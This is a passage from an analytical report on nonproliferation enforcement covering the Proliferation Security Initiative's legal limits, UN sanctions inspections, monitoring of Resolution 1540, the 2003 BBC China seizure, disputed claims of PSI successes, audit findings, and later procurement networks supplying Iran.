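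The time limit prevents a flag state from blocking a search by not replying, at least once it has acknowledged the request. Liberia and Panama agreed to a limit of only two hours. But silence seems to authorise only a search. The Marshall Islands keeps the first right to seize the cargo and prosecute, although it can waive this in favour of the United States. An American crew could therefore find a cargo in a lawful search but have no legal right to keep it, much as happened on the So San.

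The agreement also excludes government ships and covers only vessels of the two countries that signed it. Ahlström describes the So San as registered in Cambodia, which has since endorsed the PSI but was not among the 11 countries with a boarding agreement.

Treaties can extend this kind of consent to many countries at once. The 1988 Suppression of Unlawful Acts (SUA) Convention, a maritime safety treaty, requires its parties to prosecute or extradite people who commit unlawful acts against ships. In 2005 states agreed on a protocol that requires its parties to make it a crime to transport weapons of mass destruction, related materials and delivery systems. The protocol also sets up a procedure for boarding ships, which still requires the flag state's consent.

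Some critics of the draft thought the new offences were too vague and feared they would hamper legitimate trade. Others questioned whether the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, was the right place to negotiate them. Still, the protocol partly addresses the So San problem, because a flag state with these offences in its law has a reason to seize the cargo as well as allow the search.

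### Inspections under UN sanctions

The Security Council later adopted stricter rules for North Korea. Resolution 1874, adopted in June 2009 after a North Korean nuclear test, calls on states to inspect suspect cargo in their ports and airports. On the high seas they still need the flag state's consent, but a flag state that refuses must order the ship to a suitable port for inspection. Any state that finds banned goods must seize and dispose of them. The Council had already banned North Korean missile exports in 2006, so a state that found a cargo like the So San's today would have to seize it.

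The PSI cannot create duties of this kind, but its members can use their contacts and training to carry them out. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about Resolution 1874 and notes that later resolutions more precisely defined the powers to inspect North Korean trade. These sanctions remain in force, and The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance* describes a recent three-month naval deployment to support them. Monitoring has weakened, however. In 2024, Russia vetoed an extension for the UN experts who had documented violations, including Russia's own (Kenyon 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*).

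The inspection rules for Iran are more disputed. Resolution 1929, adopted in 2010, created similar but somewhat weaker rules, which the Council lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. They returned in late September 2025, about a month after France, Germany and Britain triggered the deal's procedure for restoring sanctions. At Pacific Shield 25 that December, PSI participants promised to carry out the "recently reapplied" resolutions, particularly the parts on interdiction, seizure and disposal.

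Russia does not accept that the sanctions returned. It maintains that the resolution behind the nuclear deal expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the matter. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reported a dispute over the committee that should oversee the sanctions. The dispute came a day after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council.

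On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate of the experts monitoring the Iran sanctions. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. The veto left the experts' mandate to expire on 26 September but did not lift the sanctions, as i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026) noted. Governments that recognise the sanctions can still search and seize cargo in their own ports. A flag state that shares Russia's view will probably refuse to cooperate at sea.

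### Objections to the PSI

China has questioned the PSI's legality from the start, and it had the word "interdict" removed from the draft of Resolution 1540. In March 2006 Indonesia turned down a request to join from US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice because it believed the PSI violated the law of the sea. According to NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, Indonesia's defence minister said three months later that the country might cooperate case by case.

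In spring 2004 the United States proposed using its special forces to police shipping in the Strait of Malacca as an extension of the PSI. Indonesia and Malaysia both refused, though Malaysia endorsed the PSI in 2014.

The participants reply that they claim no new powers. The White House (2003) said that the PSI would "reinforce, not replace" other measures against proliferation, and the participants repeated at their 2023 meeting that they act within national and international law. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the Statement is unlawful, but in giving it the participants concede that the PSI leaves the gaps in the law open. A passage published by the US National Academies describes such arrangements as useful but also states that they have created no new international legal authority.

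Some lawyers worried more about what the PSI might become. Byers (2003), in *Policing the Seas and Skies*, warned of greater instability if the United States managed to include a right of pre-emptive self-defence in the PSI. The Statement contains no such right. Ahlström was uneasy about its promise to respect "relevant" international law, because outsiders might suspect that participants would decide for themselves which law was relevant. He also thought participants were trying to get around the law of the sea with Council resolutions and side treaties. He would have preferred to see them amend the main convention, as states had adapted the law to deal with slavery, piracy and drugs.

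The United States has had trouble making that case because it has never joined the convention. In 2008 Admiral Patrick Walsh, then the US Navy's second most senior officer, told a Senate committee that staying outside it "inhibits us in our efforts to expand" the PSI.

India has sent observers to PSI exercises since at least 2007 but has not joined. One likely concern is selectivity, because the Statement's definition of a state "of proliferation concern" could include India, even though India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so did not break it by building nuclear weapons. Ahlström criticises the definition for ignoring which treaties a state has accepted.

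Participants can answer that the Statement describes conduct and names no country, and that any state willing to accept the principles may join. But they still choose which shipments to pursue, and that choice can depend heavily on the customer. In the So San case, Washington released missiles to a friendly government, and several experts thought it would not have released them to Iran.

The PSI's secrecy makes these complaints difficult to settle. Participants generally do not publish their interdictions, and the Statement commits them to protecting classified information. They have good reason, since announcing a seizure may reveal who supplied the tip. Since 2007, Congress has required American agencies to report on their PSI plans, but that covers only one participant. Unless governments disclose where they stopped a ship, whose consent they had and what law they used to keep the cargo,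 outsiders cannot check whether they acted legally.

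## How Resolution 1540 is monitored and how far states have carried it out

More is public about Resolution 1540 than about the PSI, because nearly every government has described its laws to the UN in writing. The 1540 Committee collects these accounts, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose sanctions. If a state reports a law that it never enforces, the Committee can do little more than ask questions, offer help and inform the Security Council. Any of the 15 Council members can also block much of the Committee's work by objecting.

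### How the Committee follows a state's progress

Monitoring starts with a national report, in which a government lists the measures it has taken or plans to take. The Committee's Group of Experts, which has posts for nine specialists, uses the report and other official information to fill in a matrix for each state. The matrix divides the resolution into duties, such as banning the manufacture of weapons or controlling re-exports, and treats nuclear, chemical and biological weapons separately. For each duty, the experts record whether the state has a law and whether the law provides for penalties or other enforcement.

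A gap in the matrix may mean that the state has no such law, or only that the experts have not found one. The Committee describes the matrix as a reference tool, not a measure of compliance. Some of the underlying reports are also old. Liberia last submitted one in 2013, and in April 2026 UN staff were still discussing a possible revision with officials there, according to UNODA.

The Committee also encourages each state to name a point of contact, an official who handles its questions. It trains these officials in regional courses, two of which took place in 2024, in Beijing and Addis Ababa. Another followed in Panama City in December 2025, the first in Latin America and the Caribbean since 2016, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

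A state can then write a voluntary action plan that sets out which gaps it will close first. Costa Rica has been working on one since August 2025. Its second workshop, held in April 2026 and paid for by Germany, brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. Even a small country with no nuclear industry has to coordinate that many offices, which helps explain why the work takes years.

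States that lack money or skills can ask the Committee for help, and the Committee tries to match them with a government or organisation that has offered it. This matching has often failed. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) reports 14 requests and 45 offers since the previous review, but very few offers answered a particular request and led to help. For example, a general offer of training is of limited use to a ministry that needs someone to draft a brokering law.

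In November 2024 the Committee approved changes to pass on requests for assistance faster. A year later, 46 states and 20 international organisations were offering assistance, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), but only five new requests had arrived in 2025. So there seems to be no shortage of willing donors, at least on paper. But UNODA's staff say funding has become tighter, and they are looking for partners to pay for several projects, including an AI tool that would help national authorities recognise controlled goods.

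Every few years the Committee combines all this material in a comprehensive review. It held an early one in 2009. When the Council extended the Committee's mandate for ten years in 2011, it asked for one review after five years and another before the mandate came up for renewal, according to a UN background paper. The five-year review came out in 2016. The next appeared on 29 November 2022, about a year and a half after the ten-year mandate was due to end. The following day the Council extended the mandate until 30 November 2032 and asked for another review before December 2027.

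### What the figures count

UN officials often cite the number of states that have taken part in this process. Most of these figures record paperwork.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First national reports | 185 of 193 UN members (March 2026) | The government has described its measures or plans at least once | Whether the plans became law and whether the report is still accurate |
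| Points of contact | 157 of 193 (March 2026) | The government has named someone to deal with the Committee | Whether that person has any influence over customs or licensing |
| Voluntary action plans | 48 plans from 39 states (November 2025) | The government has set priorities | Whether it has carried them out |
| Export control laws in ASEAN | 6 of 11 members (March 2026) | The country has a statute | Whether officials have the staff and information to apply it |

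Diplomats quote the first row most, and it has nearly reached its maximum. In 2016, 17 states had not yet reported. Eight remained in November 2025, after the Committee had written to them again that September. The last eight reports would complete the set but reveal little about how well the other 185 countries control their exports.

The chair's written statement of November 2025 gives 48 action plans from 39 states, so some states have submitted more than one. A UN summary of a Council debate that August had instead credited 48 states with plans. The 39 states are only about a fifth of UN members, whereas 96 per cent of members have sent a first report.

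The ASEAN figure is more informative because it counts statutes. Five members still had no export control law 22 years after the Council made such controls compulsory, and some of the world's busiest shipping routes pass through the region. UNODA does present the figure as progress over the past decade, and the region's leaders are preparing a declaration on strategic trade.

### What the 2016 and 2022 reviews found

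In the 2016 review, the Committee found that states had adopted more legally binding measures since 2011. They had made the most progress on forbidding non-state actors to make, acquire or use the weapons. Many states still had gaps in their export controls and in their rules for accounting for, securing and physically protecting sensitive materials. Progress varied by region and by type of weapon. The UN reported that the Council endorsed the review in Resolution 2325 and called on all states to strengthen their controls.

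The 2022 review was similar in tone. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2025), its main findings were that states had generally strengthened their prohibitions, but some still lacked the money, technical expertise, legal frameworks or administrative capacity to carry out the resolution in full. The Committee called full implementation a long-term task, and its chair repeated the phrase in both of his 2025 briefings.

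Criminal law came first, which makes sense because a parliament can ban private chemical weapons in a single act, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already required most states to pass such a ban. An export control system needs an up-to-date list of goods, an office to decide on licences and customs officers who can recognise the goods. Transit and financial controls also depend on ports and banks. Malaysia's bill on proliferation financing came about 14 years after its export control law.

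The bans that states have adopted most widely cover finished weapons in private hands, but Khan's associates mostly sold parts and machinery. A country could therefore show strong progress on these bans and remain almost as useful to a network like Khan's as Malaysia was in 2002.

Some of the recorded progress may also come from better record-keeping. If a state describes an old customs law for the first time, or the experts find one on a government website, the matrix gains an entry even though border controls have not changed. The trend since 2011 is probably real, because countries such as Malaysia passed new laws, but the number of new entries probably overstates it.

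The Committee attributes the remaining gaps mainly to a lack of capacity. That is plausible for poor countries, and several Council members gave the same explanation in March 2026. It is also the explanation that the Committee's 15 member governments can most easily agree on, because none of them has to accuse another of preferring trade to controls.

The history of the shipping hubs suggests that political will matters as well. Malaysia passed an export control law only after numerous trafficking cases, and it later gave way to business complaints about the penalties. It had the officials and the money for an export control system some years before it decided to set one up. Technical assistance would have helped it write the law but probably would not have made the government want one sooner.

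### Why a law is weak evidence of enforcement

South Africa had the right laws before Resolution 1540. A matrix drawn up in 2002 would have recorded them and their criminal penalties while Tradefin was building its steelwork for Libya. The laws later helped prosecutors convict Wisser, but they did not lead anyone to inspect the factory.

The enforcement part of the matrix does not solve this problem, because a penalty written into a statute counts as an enforcement measure. It does not record how many officers a customs service has, how often they open containers, or whether a court has ever imposed the penalty. According to UNODA, officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge a system by, and that how early officials spotted risks and how thoroughly companies and other institutions carried out their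 own checks mattered just as much.

The matrix can also understate a state's ability to stop shipments. India needed only an ordinary customs offence to confiscate the missile equipment on the Ku Wol San. A state with no special law on weapons materials may still be able to stop a shipment if its customs service is honest and well informed, yet it would look worse in the matrix than a state with a modern law but no staff to enforce it.

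The Institute for Science and International Security has tried to measure more than legislation in its Peddling Peril Index, which ranks about 200 countries and territories. The index uses more than a hundred indicators in five groups: international commitments, legislation, the ability to monitor trade, the ability to prevent proliferation financing, and enforcement. Finance and enforcement carry the most weight, so a country cannot reach the top of the ranking by passing laws alone.

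This design is better for comparing countries, but it relies largely on public information. Governments publish their statutes but rarely the number of licences they refuse or shipments they miss, so part of the enforcement score must rely on indirect signs such as general levels of corruption. The weights also reflect the Institute's own judgement. A smuggler needs only one badly controlled free zone, but because the index adds the scores together, a country with such a zone may still rank well if it has strong finances and good treaties.

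Better data on prosecutions would not fully show whether a country's controls work. If a country has prosecuted nobody, its controls may have deterred traffickers or its police may not have looked. The Emirati law of 2007 raises this difficulty. To tell which explanation is right, an assessor would need to know how many suspicious shipments officials examined and what they did about them. The Committee cannot demand this information, and the states that have it usually treat it as confidential.

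### How much freedom the experts should have

The Committee's members agree in public that the resolution is important, but they disagree about how far the Committee's experts should be able to act on their own. The experts currently need approval for each activity under a no-objection procedure, which lets any member block it.

The United States has wanted to loosen this since at least May 2022, when it argued that the experts should have a clear mandate and not need "individual approval for each and every action". It said no other Council body worked under such "self-defeating constraints". In the August 2025 debate, the American delegate accused Russia of keeping the experts away from training courses and conferences, especially ones that Western countries paid for or that dealt with topics such as synthetic pathogens. The delegate said Russia had also recently objected to an expert attending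 a forum on how countries carry out the Biological Weapons Convention.

Britain has made the same complaint more cautiously. In *The UK reaffirms its commitment to working with all Council members*, Britain's delegate called the objections "unwarranted" and "actively counterproductive" but attributed them only to "some Committee members". The Committee settles these questions in private, so the public account of who blocked what comes mostly from one side.

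*Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a Joint Briefing* sets out Russia's position. Evstigneeva said that the Committee's mandate covers monitoring and coordinating assistance, and that Russia would reject any attempt to give it "oversight, control, and attributive functions". "Attributive" presumably refers to deciding who is to blame for a violation. In her view, the experts are part of the Committee's support staff and act only under its direction. Russia had already warned in March 2024 that the Committee could become a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs.

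This view has some merit. The sponsors won votes in 2004 partly by assuring other governments that the resolution was "not about enforcement", and states report voluntarily. If the experts began to grade or accuse countries, some governments might stop sending information, most of which the Committee cannot get any other way.

But the argument does not explain the objections that Western governments describe, because an expert who attends a workshop on biological weapons legislation gains no power over the countries taking part. Russia's better argument is that the Committee should stay out of subjects that belong to other bodies. In August 2025 Russia's delegate named counter-terrorism, digital development and sanctions among the topics that others were "artificially introducing". This may justify refusing some invitations, but it is harder to see how it applies to the biological weapons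 convention, since the resolution covers biological weapons as well as nuclear and chemical ones.

Three of the nine expert posts were vacant in July 2025 and still vacant in March 2026, when the Committee was considering how to fill them. The six remaining experts have to keep 193 matrices up to date and help with action plans and requests for assistance. In January 2026 the Secretary-General appointed one of them, Luiz Carlos de Faria, a former Brazilian naval engineer and IAEA inspector, to coordinate the group.

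### The failed work programme of 2025

Each January the Committee is supposed to send the Council a programme of work for the year. Algeria, which held the Council's presidency in January 2025, wrote that the Committee was still considering its draft and would report by 7 March. Members went through six versions but never agreed on a programme for 2025.

The American delegate said China had prevented agreement by promoting a "false narrative" about the harm export controls do to trade. China's delegate rejected this. Earlier in the same debate, China had called for an end to restrictions on developing countries' peaceful use of technology, and Pakistan had warned that the export control groups must not become "exclusive clubs". Pakistan had raised much the same objection to the suppliers' lists in 2004. The duty to control exports is binding, but the members have never fully agreed on how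 far other countries' lists should shape it.

The Committee did a fair amount of work without a programme. It approved the voluntary guide to export controls in September 2025, visited four states at their invitation to help with their action plans, and took part in 26 outreach events over the year. But it had held only four formal meetings by mid-November, compared with seven in 2024.

In 2026 the Committee adopted a programme after a single draft, with minor changes. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who works on the resolution at the UN, told UNODA that Britain, the Committee's vice-chair since 2011, knew the other members' positions well and deliberately left out subjects that could have caused a dispute. The programme concentrates on assistance, drawing more states into the Committee's activities, and timing meetings so that more of them can attend. Leaving out disputed subjects was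 a sensible way to get agreement, but it did not settle the question of the experts' freedom.

### Two years without agreed chairs

The difficulty over the programme overlapped with a larger dispute over who would chair the Council's committees. Elected members normally chair them, and all 15 Council members have to accept the list of chairs as a package. In 2025 they did not agree until 29 May. The 1540 Committee, chaired by Ambassador Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, therefore held its annual briefing in August instead of in the first quarter, when it was due.

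The delay in 2026 has been longer. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) traces it first to American opposition to Colombia's request to chair the Haiti sanctions committee. Colombia gave up that request in December 2025, but the members then could not agree on the Iran sanctions committee. China and Russia maintain that this committee no longer exists, so they will not accept a list that includes it. The United States, Britain, France and several other members insist that it exists and must have a chair.

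The package rule also leaves the 1540 Committee without a chair, although Resolution 1540 has nothing directly to do with this dispute. Colombia proposed that members agree on the Iran chair orally, let the Iran committee appoint that person itself, and then publish a list of all the other chairs. Most members seem to have accepted this, but China and Russia apparently did not, because the plan required a meeting of a committee that they say does not exist.

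In the meantime, the country holding the Council's monthly presidency acts as chair of every committee. The chair of the 1540 Committee passed from Britain in February to the United States, Bahrain, China and, by June, Colombia. These temporary chairs carry out only the more urgent duties, because they also have the presidency to run and because some members believe that normal committee work would reduce the pressure to settle the dispute.

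The 1540 Committee has probably suffered less from this than the sanctions committees. It does not decide whom to sanction or which exemptions to allow, and the experts and UN staff do much of its daily work. Britain submitted the work programme in February and the United States gave the annual briefing in March, so the committee met its main deadlines. But a caretaker who serves for a month has little time to press a reluctant member to approve a new expert, or to find out why a request for help has gone unanswered.

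On 19 August 2026 the ten elected members and the five countries due to join the Council made a joint public appeal. Their statement, published by Latvia's Foreign Ministry as *Joint press stakeout on subsidiary bodies*, called the delay the longest in the Council's history and said it had disrupted the committees' work and weakened their contact with other UN members. It did not name the countries responsible. An analyst at the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, said in Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the return of the Iran sanctions. Russia's ambassador blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider outdated sanctions.

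By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the appeal had led to an agreement on the chairs. When the Council met on 17 September to vote on the Iran sanctions experts, Russia objected even to holding the discussion, Anadolu reported.

### The review due by December 2027

Preparations for the next comprehensive review have continued despite all this. In December 2025 the Committee adopted a paper on how to conduct it. The experts then began updating the matrices, and the Committee invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026. Britain intends to revise its entire matrix with input from several government departments. At the end of June the experts briefed a senior UNODA official on their progress.

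The timetable is tight. Navalta said that UN staff cuts have slowed translation, and that the Committee had to plan around this and the vacancies among the experts. The review also depends on how many governments answered the request for information. If a country has not updated its report for a decade, the experts have to search for its newer laws themselves, and they can do less of that with three posts vacant.

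The Committee last revised the matrix form in 2017. In August 2025 South Korea asked it to consider whether the form still adequately covered new science and technology. A new form could record newer risks, such as electronic transfers of designs, in more detail, but it would also make the 2027 figures harder to compare with those of 2022. The Committee would have to agree on the changes by the same no-objection procedure that has kept its experts away from conferences.

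## What interdiction and export controls have stopped since 2003

The 1540 Committee's matrices do not record how many shipments each state has stopped, so outsiders depend on the cases that governments choose to disclose or prosecute. The most important is still the 2003 interception of the BBC China, a freighter carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts towards Libya.

### The BBC China and Libya's decision

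American and British intelligence learned in September 2003 that a ship would leave a Gulf port with centrifuge parts for Libya, according to officials cited in Dawn that December. The Americans and British alerted the German authorities, who contacted the ship's owner, a Hamburg company, shortly after the ship cleared the Suez Canal. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004) reported that officials found the company extremely cooperative. The company told the captain to head for Italy, and a US Navy ship followed the freighter across the Mediterranean.

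Salisbury, writing for RUSI, retells an account of the stop at Taranto in which American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. US military trucks then took the five containers of centrifuge parts to a guarded warehouse nearby. Customs officers could not have identified those five from the ship's manifest, but Western intelligence had informants inside the network.

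Even so, the officials who boarded the ship missed some centrifuge components, which later reached Libya, as Kerr notes in *PSI Lacks Sweet Libya Skills* (2005). The National Interest's *Polishing Up the Story on the PSI* (2004) also mentions enrichment equipment that arrived in Libya, where American investigators took charge of it. These may be the same parts. The ship's cargo was the fourth consignment from the Malaysian factory, so the first three had apparently passed through Dubai without being stopped.

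The secret talks on Libya's weapons had begun about seven months before the seizure. According to *From the Shores of Tripoli*, an account of the negotiations, they had stalled by October. Libya had agreed in principle to let American and British experts visit suspect sites, but it had set no date and had not admitted to having any banned weapons. Its leader, Muammar Qadhafi, seemed to be losing interest as American forces struggled in Iraq. Libya let the experts in shortly after the seizure. They visited again in December, and Libya renounced its programmes on the 19th.

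According to Salisbury, the parts were useful to the negotiators because they were physical proof, which let the Americans and British show Libya how much they knew without revealing all their sources. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) also stresses intelligence. Tobey, a former member of the White House's National Security Council staff, thinks it helped persuade the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed against adversaries who seemed to know everything.

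Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* gives more weight to economics. Libya had been under American sanctions since 1986 and UN sanctions since 1992, and it had approached the Clinton administration in the late 1990s hoping to end its isolation. On this view, Qadhafi had probably decided that he needed Western contracts and markets more than the weapons.

The two explanations are compatible. The seizure cannot explain why Libya opened the talks, but the timing suggests that it made Libya accept inspections sooner. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, went further, saying the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision. Adam Ereli, the department's deputy spokesman, said one could argue for a causal link but that it was hard to reach a definitive conclusion.

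Oddly, Libya was still importing centrifuge parts while it negotiated. The National Interest cites David Albright's suggestion that the Libyans were hedging and hoped to use the centrifuges as a bargaining chip. If so, the seizure weakened that hedge. The magazine also speculates that Libya may have wanted the cargo to be intercepted, but it offers no evidence.

### The dispute over credit

American officials contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, about whether the seizure was a success for the PSI. On 22 December 2003 the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, credited the seizure to the intelligence agencies and their existing work with foreign governments, and called the PSI "a more recent development". Nine days later Ereli said the operation showed that the PSI was "producing results". Bolton and Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, repeatedly made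 the same claim in 2004. Rice made it again in late May 2005, when she also wrongly said that the cargo had come from North Korea.

John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, said the operation was "separate" from the PSI and came out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network (Boese 2005, *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*). A foreign official who knew the operation told Boese that it was in the spirit of the PSI "but it was not a PSI operation".

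Wolf's version is more convincing. He was in a position to know, and he had no obvious reason to play down the PSI, which he called a "very important initiative if made to work". The dates also support his version, since participants had agreed on the Statement of Interdiction Principles only a month before the ship reached Taranto. *From the Shores of Tripoli* says the Americans tracked the ship for nearly a year, which would mean they started before the PSI existed. That is hard to reconcile with a first tip in September, unless they were already watching the ship and only then learned what it would carry.

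Germany and Italy were both founding participants in the PSI and had just promised to share information quickly, so their new contacts may have saved some time. But The National Interest doubts that either country would have refused to stop a ship if the United States was certain it carried such a cargo. Boese also notes that Germany had intercepted shipments before the PSI began.

Rice retreated within days of her last claim. On 31 May 2005 she said only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action", and Boucher explained that other efforts had contributed. Stephen Rademaker, another senior State Department official, argued that nobody could really say whether a given operation belonged to the PSI. He would count any successful operation involving participating countries as a PSI success. That definition would include seizures that the same governments would have made without the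 PSI.

### The PSI's claimed successes

The definition matters because officials used it to produce impressive totals. In May 2005 Rice spoke of 11 successful efforts with ten partners in the previous nine months. *Interdiction*, a 2010 paper by the maritime policy analyst Valencia, gives the same 11 as the total since the PSI began, then reports later totals of 12 and, by the fifth anniversary in 2008, more than 30. In the month of that anniversary, two former officials, Robert Joseph and Brendan Melley, wrote that "dozens of interdictions" had slowed nuclear and missile programmes in Asia and the Middle East.

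No public list supports these figures. In *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*, Boese (2008) reports that American officials did not know the full total themselves, because participants keep some operations secret from one another. At the anniversary conference, however, the US government described five cases:

| Date | Cargo and destination | How governments stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers that Iran could use in its heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip |
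| November 2006 | Chromium-nickel steel plates for Iran, possibly for missiles | A third country stopped the plates and returned them to the country they came from |
| February 2007 | Eight vibration test systems and eight humidity chambers for Syria, suitable for testing missile parts | Port authorities acted on a tip, seized the American equipment and sent it back |
| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate for Iran, used to make solid rocket propellant | The shipment went to an Asian port instead, and the government there sent it back |
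| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo on a Syrian plane's planned round trip to North Korea | A country refused overflight after an American warning, and the flight did not take place |

None of these descriptions mentions a boarding at sea. The first case is ordinary export licensing, and at least three of the five depended on a tip. The US government did not name the countries that acted, so outsiders cannot ask them whether the PSI made a difference.

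Boese points out that four of the five transactions conflicted with national law or a UN resolution, so no one can know whether the countries would have stopped them without the PSI. The exception in his count is the test equipment for Syria, which a foreign firm had bought as an intermediary. This case looks like the best evidence for the PSI's own contribution, although the equipment was American and US re-export controls may well have applied to it.

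Some claimed successes are ambiguous even when the ship's movements are public. In the summer of 2009, an American destroyer shadowed the Kang Nam 1, a North Korean freighter bound for Myanmar and suspected of carrying banned cargo. The freighter turned back. The head of the US Navy credited the Security Council's new resolution on North Korea, and Valencia notes that at least three ports had refused the ship entry. He also reports a theory that an American envoy had persuaded Malaysia to block the payment, after which Myanmar asked the ship to turn back. Another theory was that North Korea had sent the ship as bait to embarrass the United States. Nobody inspected the cargo on that voyage, so it is hard to know which explanation is right.

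The bait theory is somewhat plausible because suspicions about ships have often been wrong. Hong Kong had detained the same ship in 2006 and found no cargo. India searched another North Korean freighter, the Mu San, in August 2009 and found nothing illegal. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but a search in Saudi Arabia found none.

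In July 2009 the United Arab Emirates found ten containers of weapons on a ship sailing from North Korea to Iran, and that December Thai authorities seized North Korean arms at Bangkok's main airport after an American tip. According to public accounts, these were conventional arms, although parts held in the Emirates supposedly delayed an Iranian missile test. Governments can evidently cooperate on an interdiction without joining the PSI. India had stayed out of it, but in August 2008, at Washington's request, it blocked a North Korean plane from delivering cargo to Iran.

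### What the auditors found

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has repeatedly asked how American officials know whether the PSI works. It recommended performance indicators in a classified 2006 report, and a 2007 law also called for them. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008) found that none of the agencies involved had set any. Its 2012 review, *Proliferation Security Initiative*, reached much the same conclusion about the four agencies it examined.

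By then the agencies had taken part in 22 meetings, exercises and other activities in three years, and the number of endorsing countries had risen from 93 to 98. Neither figure shows whether trafficking became harder. The FBI used its attendance, including at least one exercise a year, as a performance indicator. The State Department's indicator was more ambitious, an effective global network against trafficking, but the department kept changing how it measured progress. It missed its 2009 target of 100 endorsing countries and set no target for the next two years.

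Officials told the auditors that counting interdictions would mislead, because a rise could mean either that governments had become better at finding illicit cargo or that there was more of it to find. The officials also said that the PSI builds the ability to interdict but does not include interdictions themselves, and that they could not credit successful interdictions to PSI activities. This position is sensible, but it is very different from what senior officials had claimed about the BBC China.

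GAO suggested tracing the effects of the PSI step by step. An agency would record what it spent on a course about gaps in interdiction law, how many officials attended, what they learned and whether their countries later changed their laws. This could show that training had led to stronger powers, though not that those powers had stopped any shipments. The Defense Department partly accepted the recommendation. The State Department rejected it but said it supported this kind of analysis.

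The evidence on export control aid was no better. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2007) looked at seven places where the Khan network had reportedly operated, including Malaysia, Turkey and Dubai. The United States had spent about $9 million to improve their export controls between 2003 and 2006. But the State Department had not assessed export controls in about 60 per cent of the countries in its wider programme, and the assessments it did make could not show what American training had contributed. The Energy Department had assessed all 45 countries in its programme. Officials could point to some changes, such as Pakistan's longer control list in 2006.

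Most of the American agencies also could not readily identify which of their investigations and penalties concerned nuclear proliferation, because a search for a word such as "nuclear" might miss relevant files. GAO found that none of the people and companies publicly linked to the Khan network were on the Treasury's main sanctions list, so a bank that screened its customers against that list in 2007 would not have flagged any of them.

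### Buyers after Khan

Iran and North Korea kept buying after Khan's network collapsed. Salisbury describes both as relying heavily on their own agents in the international market, much as Khan once did for Pakistan. The two countries mostly need particular parts and materials, which a small trading company can supply. Many publicly known cases involve missiles and other weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear trade.

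The best-known supplier is Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes him as a major source of parts for Iran's missile programme from 2006 until at least 2014. He sold gyroscopes, accelerometers, high-strength steel and graphite through a network of companies. Prosecutors in New York charged him with 118 counts in April 2009 for misusing the city's banks, and federal prosecutors charged him in 2014. The State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

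American financial controls exposed Li but did not stop him, because he stayed in China. A 2023 documentary found circumstantial evidence that China had imprisoned him around 2019. A neighbour told undercover journalists that Li was in jail, and Li's older brother could not reach him.

If China did jail him, his network seems to have survived. In May 2023 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Xiangjiang Qiao, an alleged employee of Sinotech Dalian, one of Li's companies. They accuse Qiao of helping to supply Iran with isostatic graphite from 2019 to September 2022. This dense, heat-resistant material suits rocket nozzles and the nose tips of missile warheads. The United States had sanctioned Sinotech Dalian in 2014, which barred the company from using the American financial system without permission, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *USA v. Qiao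 case study* (2024). The indictment nonetheless describes two transfers through that system, of several thousand dollars each, to a company that had not appeared in public sources before.

The graphite case shows the limits of a control that another country has to enforce. Sinotech Dalian advertised graphite that exceeded the thresholds of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate missile export controls, so the regime's control list already covered it. But only China could easily inspect the factory or stop its exports. Qiao was apparently still at large in mid-2023.

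American goods have reached Iran by similar routes. The Institute for Science and International Security's *USA v. Liu case study* (2024) describes an alleged scheme that ran from May 2007 until at least July 2020. Baoxia Liu and her associates are accused of buying electronic components through several Chinese front companies, falsifying the destination in export filings, and sending the goods on to Iran for missiles and drones. American officials could use the filings in the prosecution, but for 13 years the filings apparently did not reveal where the goods were going.

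A case from June 2026 also involves Dubai. The IRS's *CEO of Iran tech company arrested on federal charge* (2026) announced the arrest of Jamshid Ghomi, a dual American and Iranian citizen. According to Iran Watch's summary of the allegations, Ghomi used eBay and PayPal to make more than 400 purchases of networking equipment between 2011 and 2015, and had it sent to intermediaries in the Emirates. He then allegedly had more than 250 tonnes of such equipment smuggled through Dubai into Iran. Iran's atomic energy organisation allegedly received some American equipment between 2017 and 2023.

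If the allegations are true, neither the American sellers nor the Emirati law of 2007 stopped the trade. That law covered listed goods, so ordinary networking equipment may not have needed an Emirati permit. American sanctions on Iran are much broader. Prosecutors charged Ghomi 15 years after the earliest purchases.

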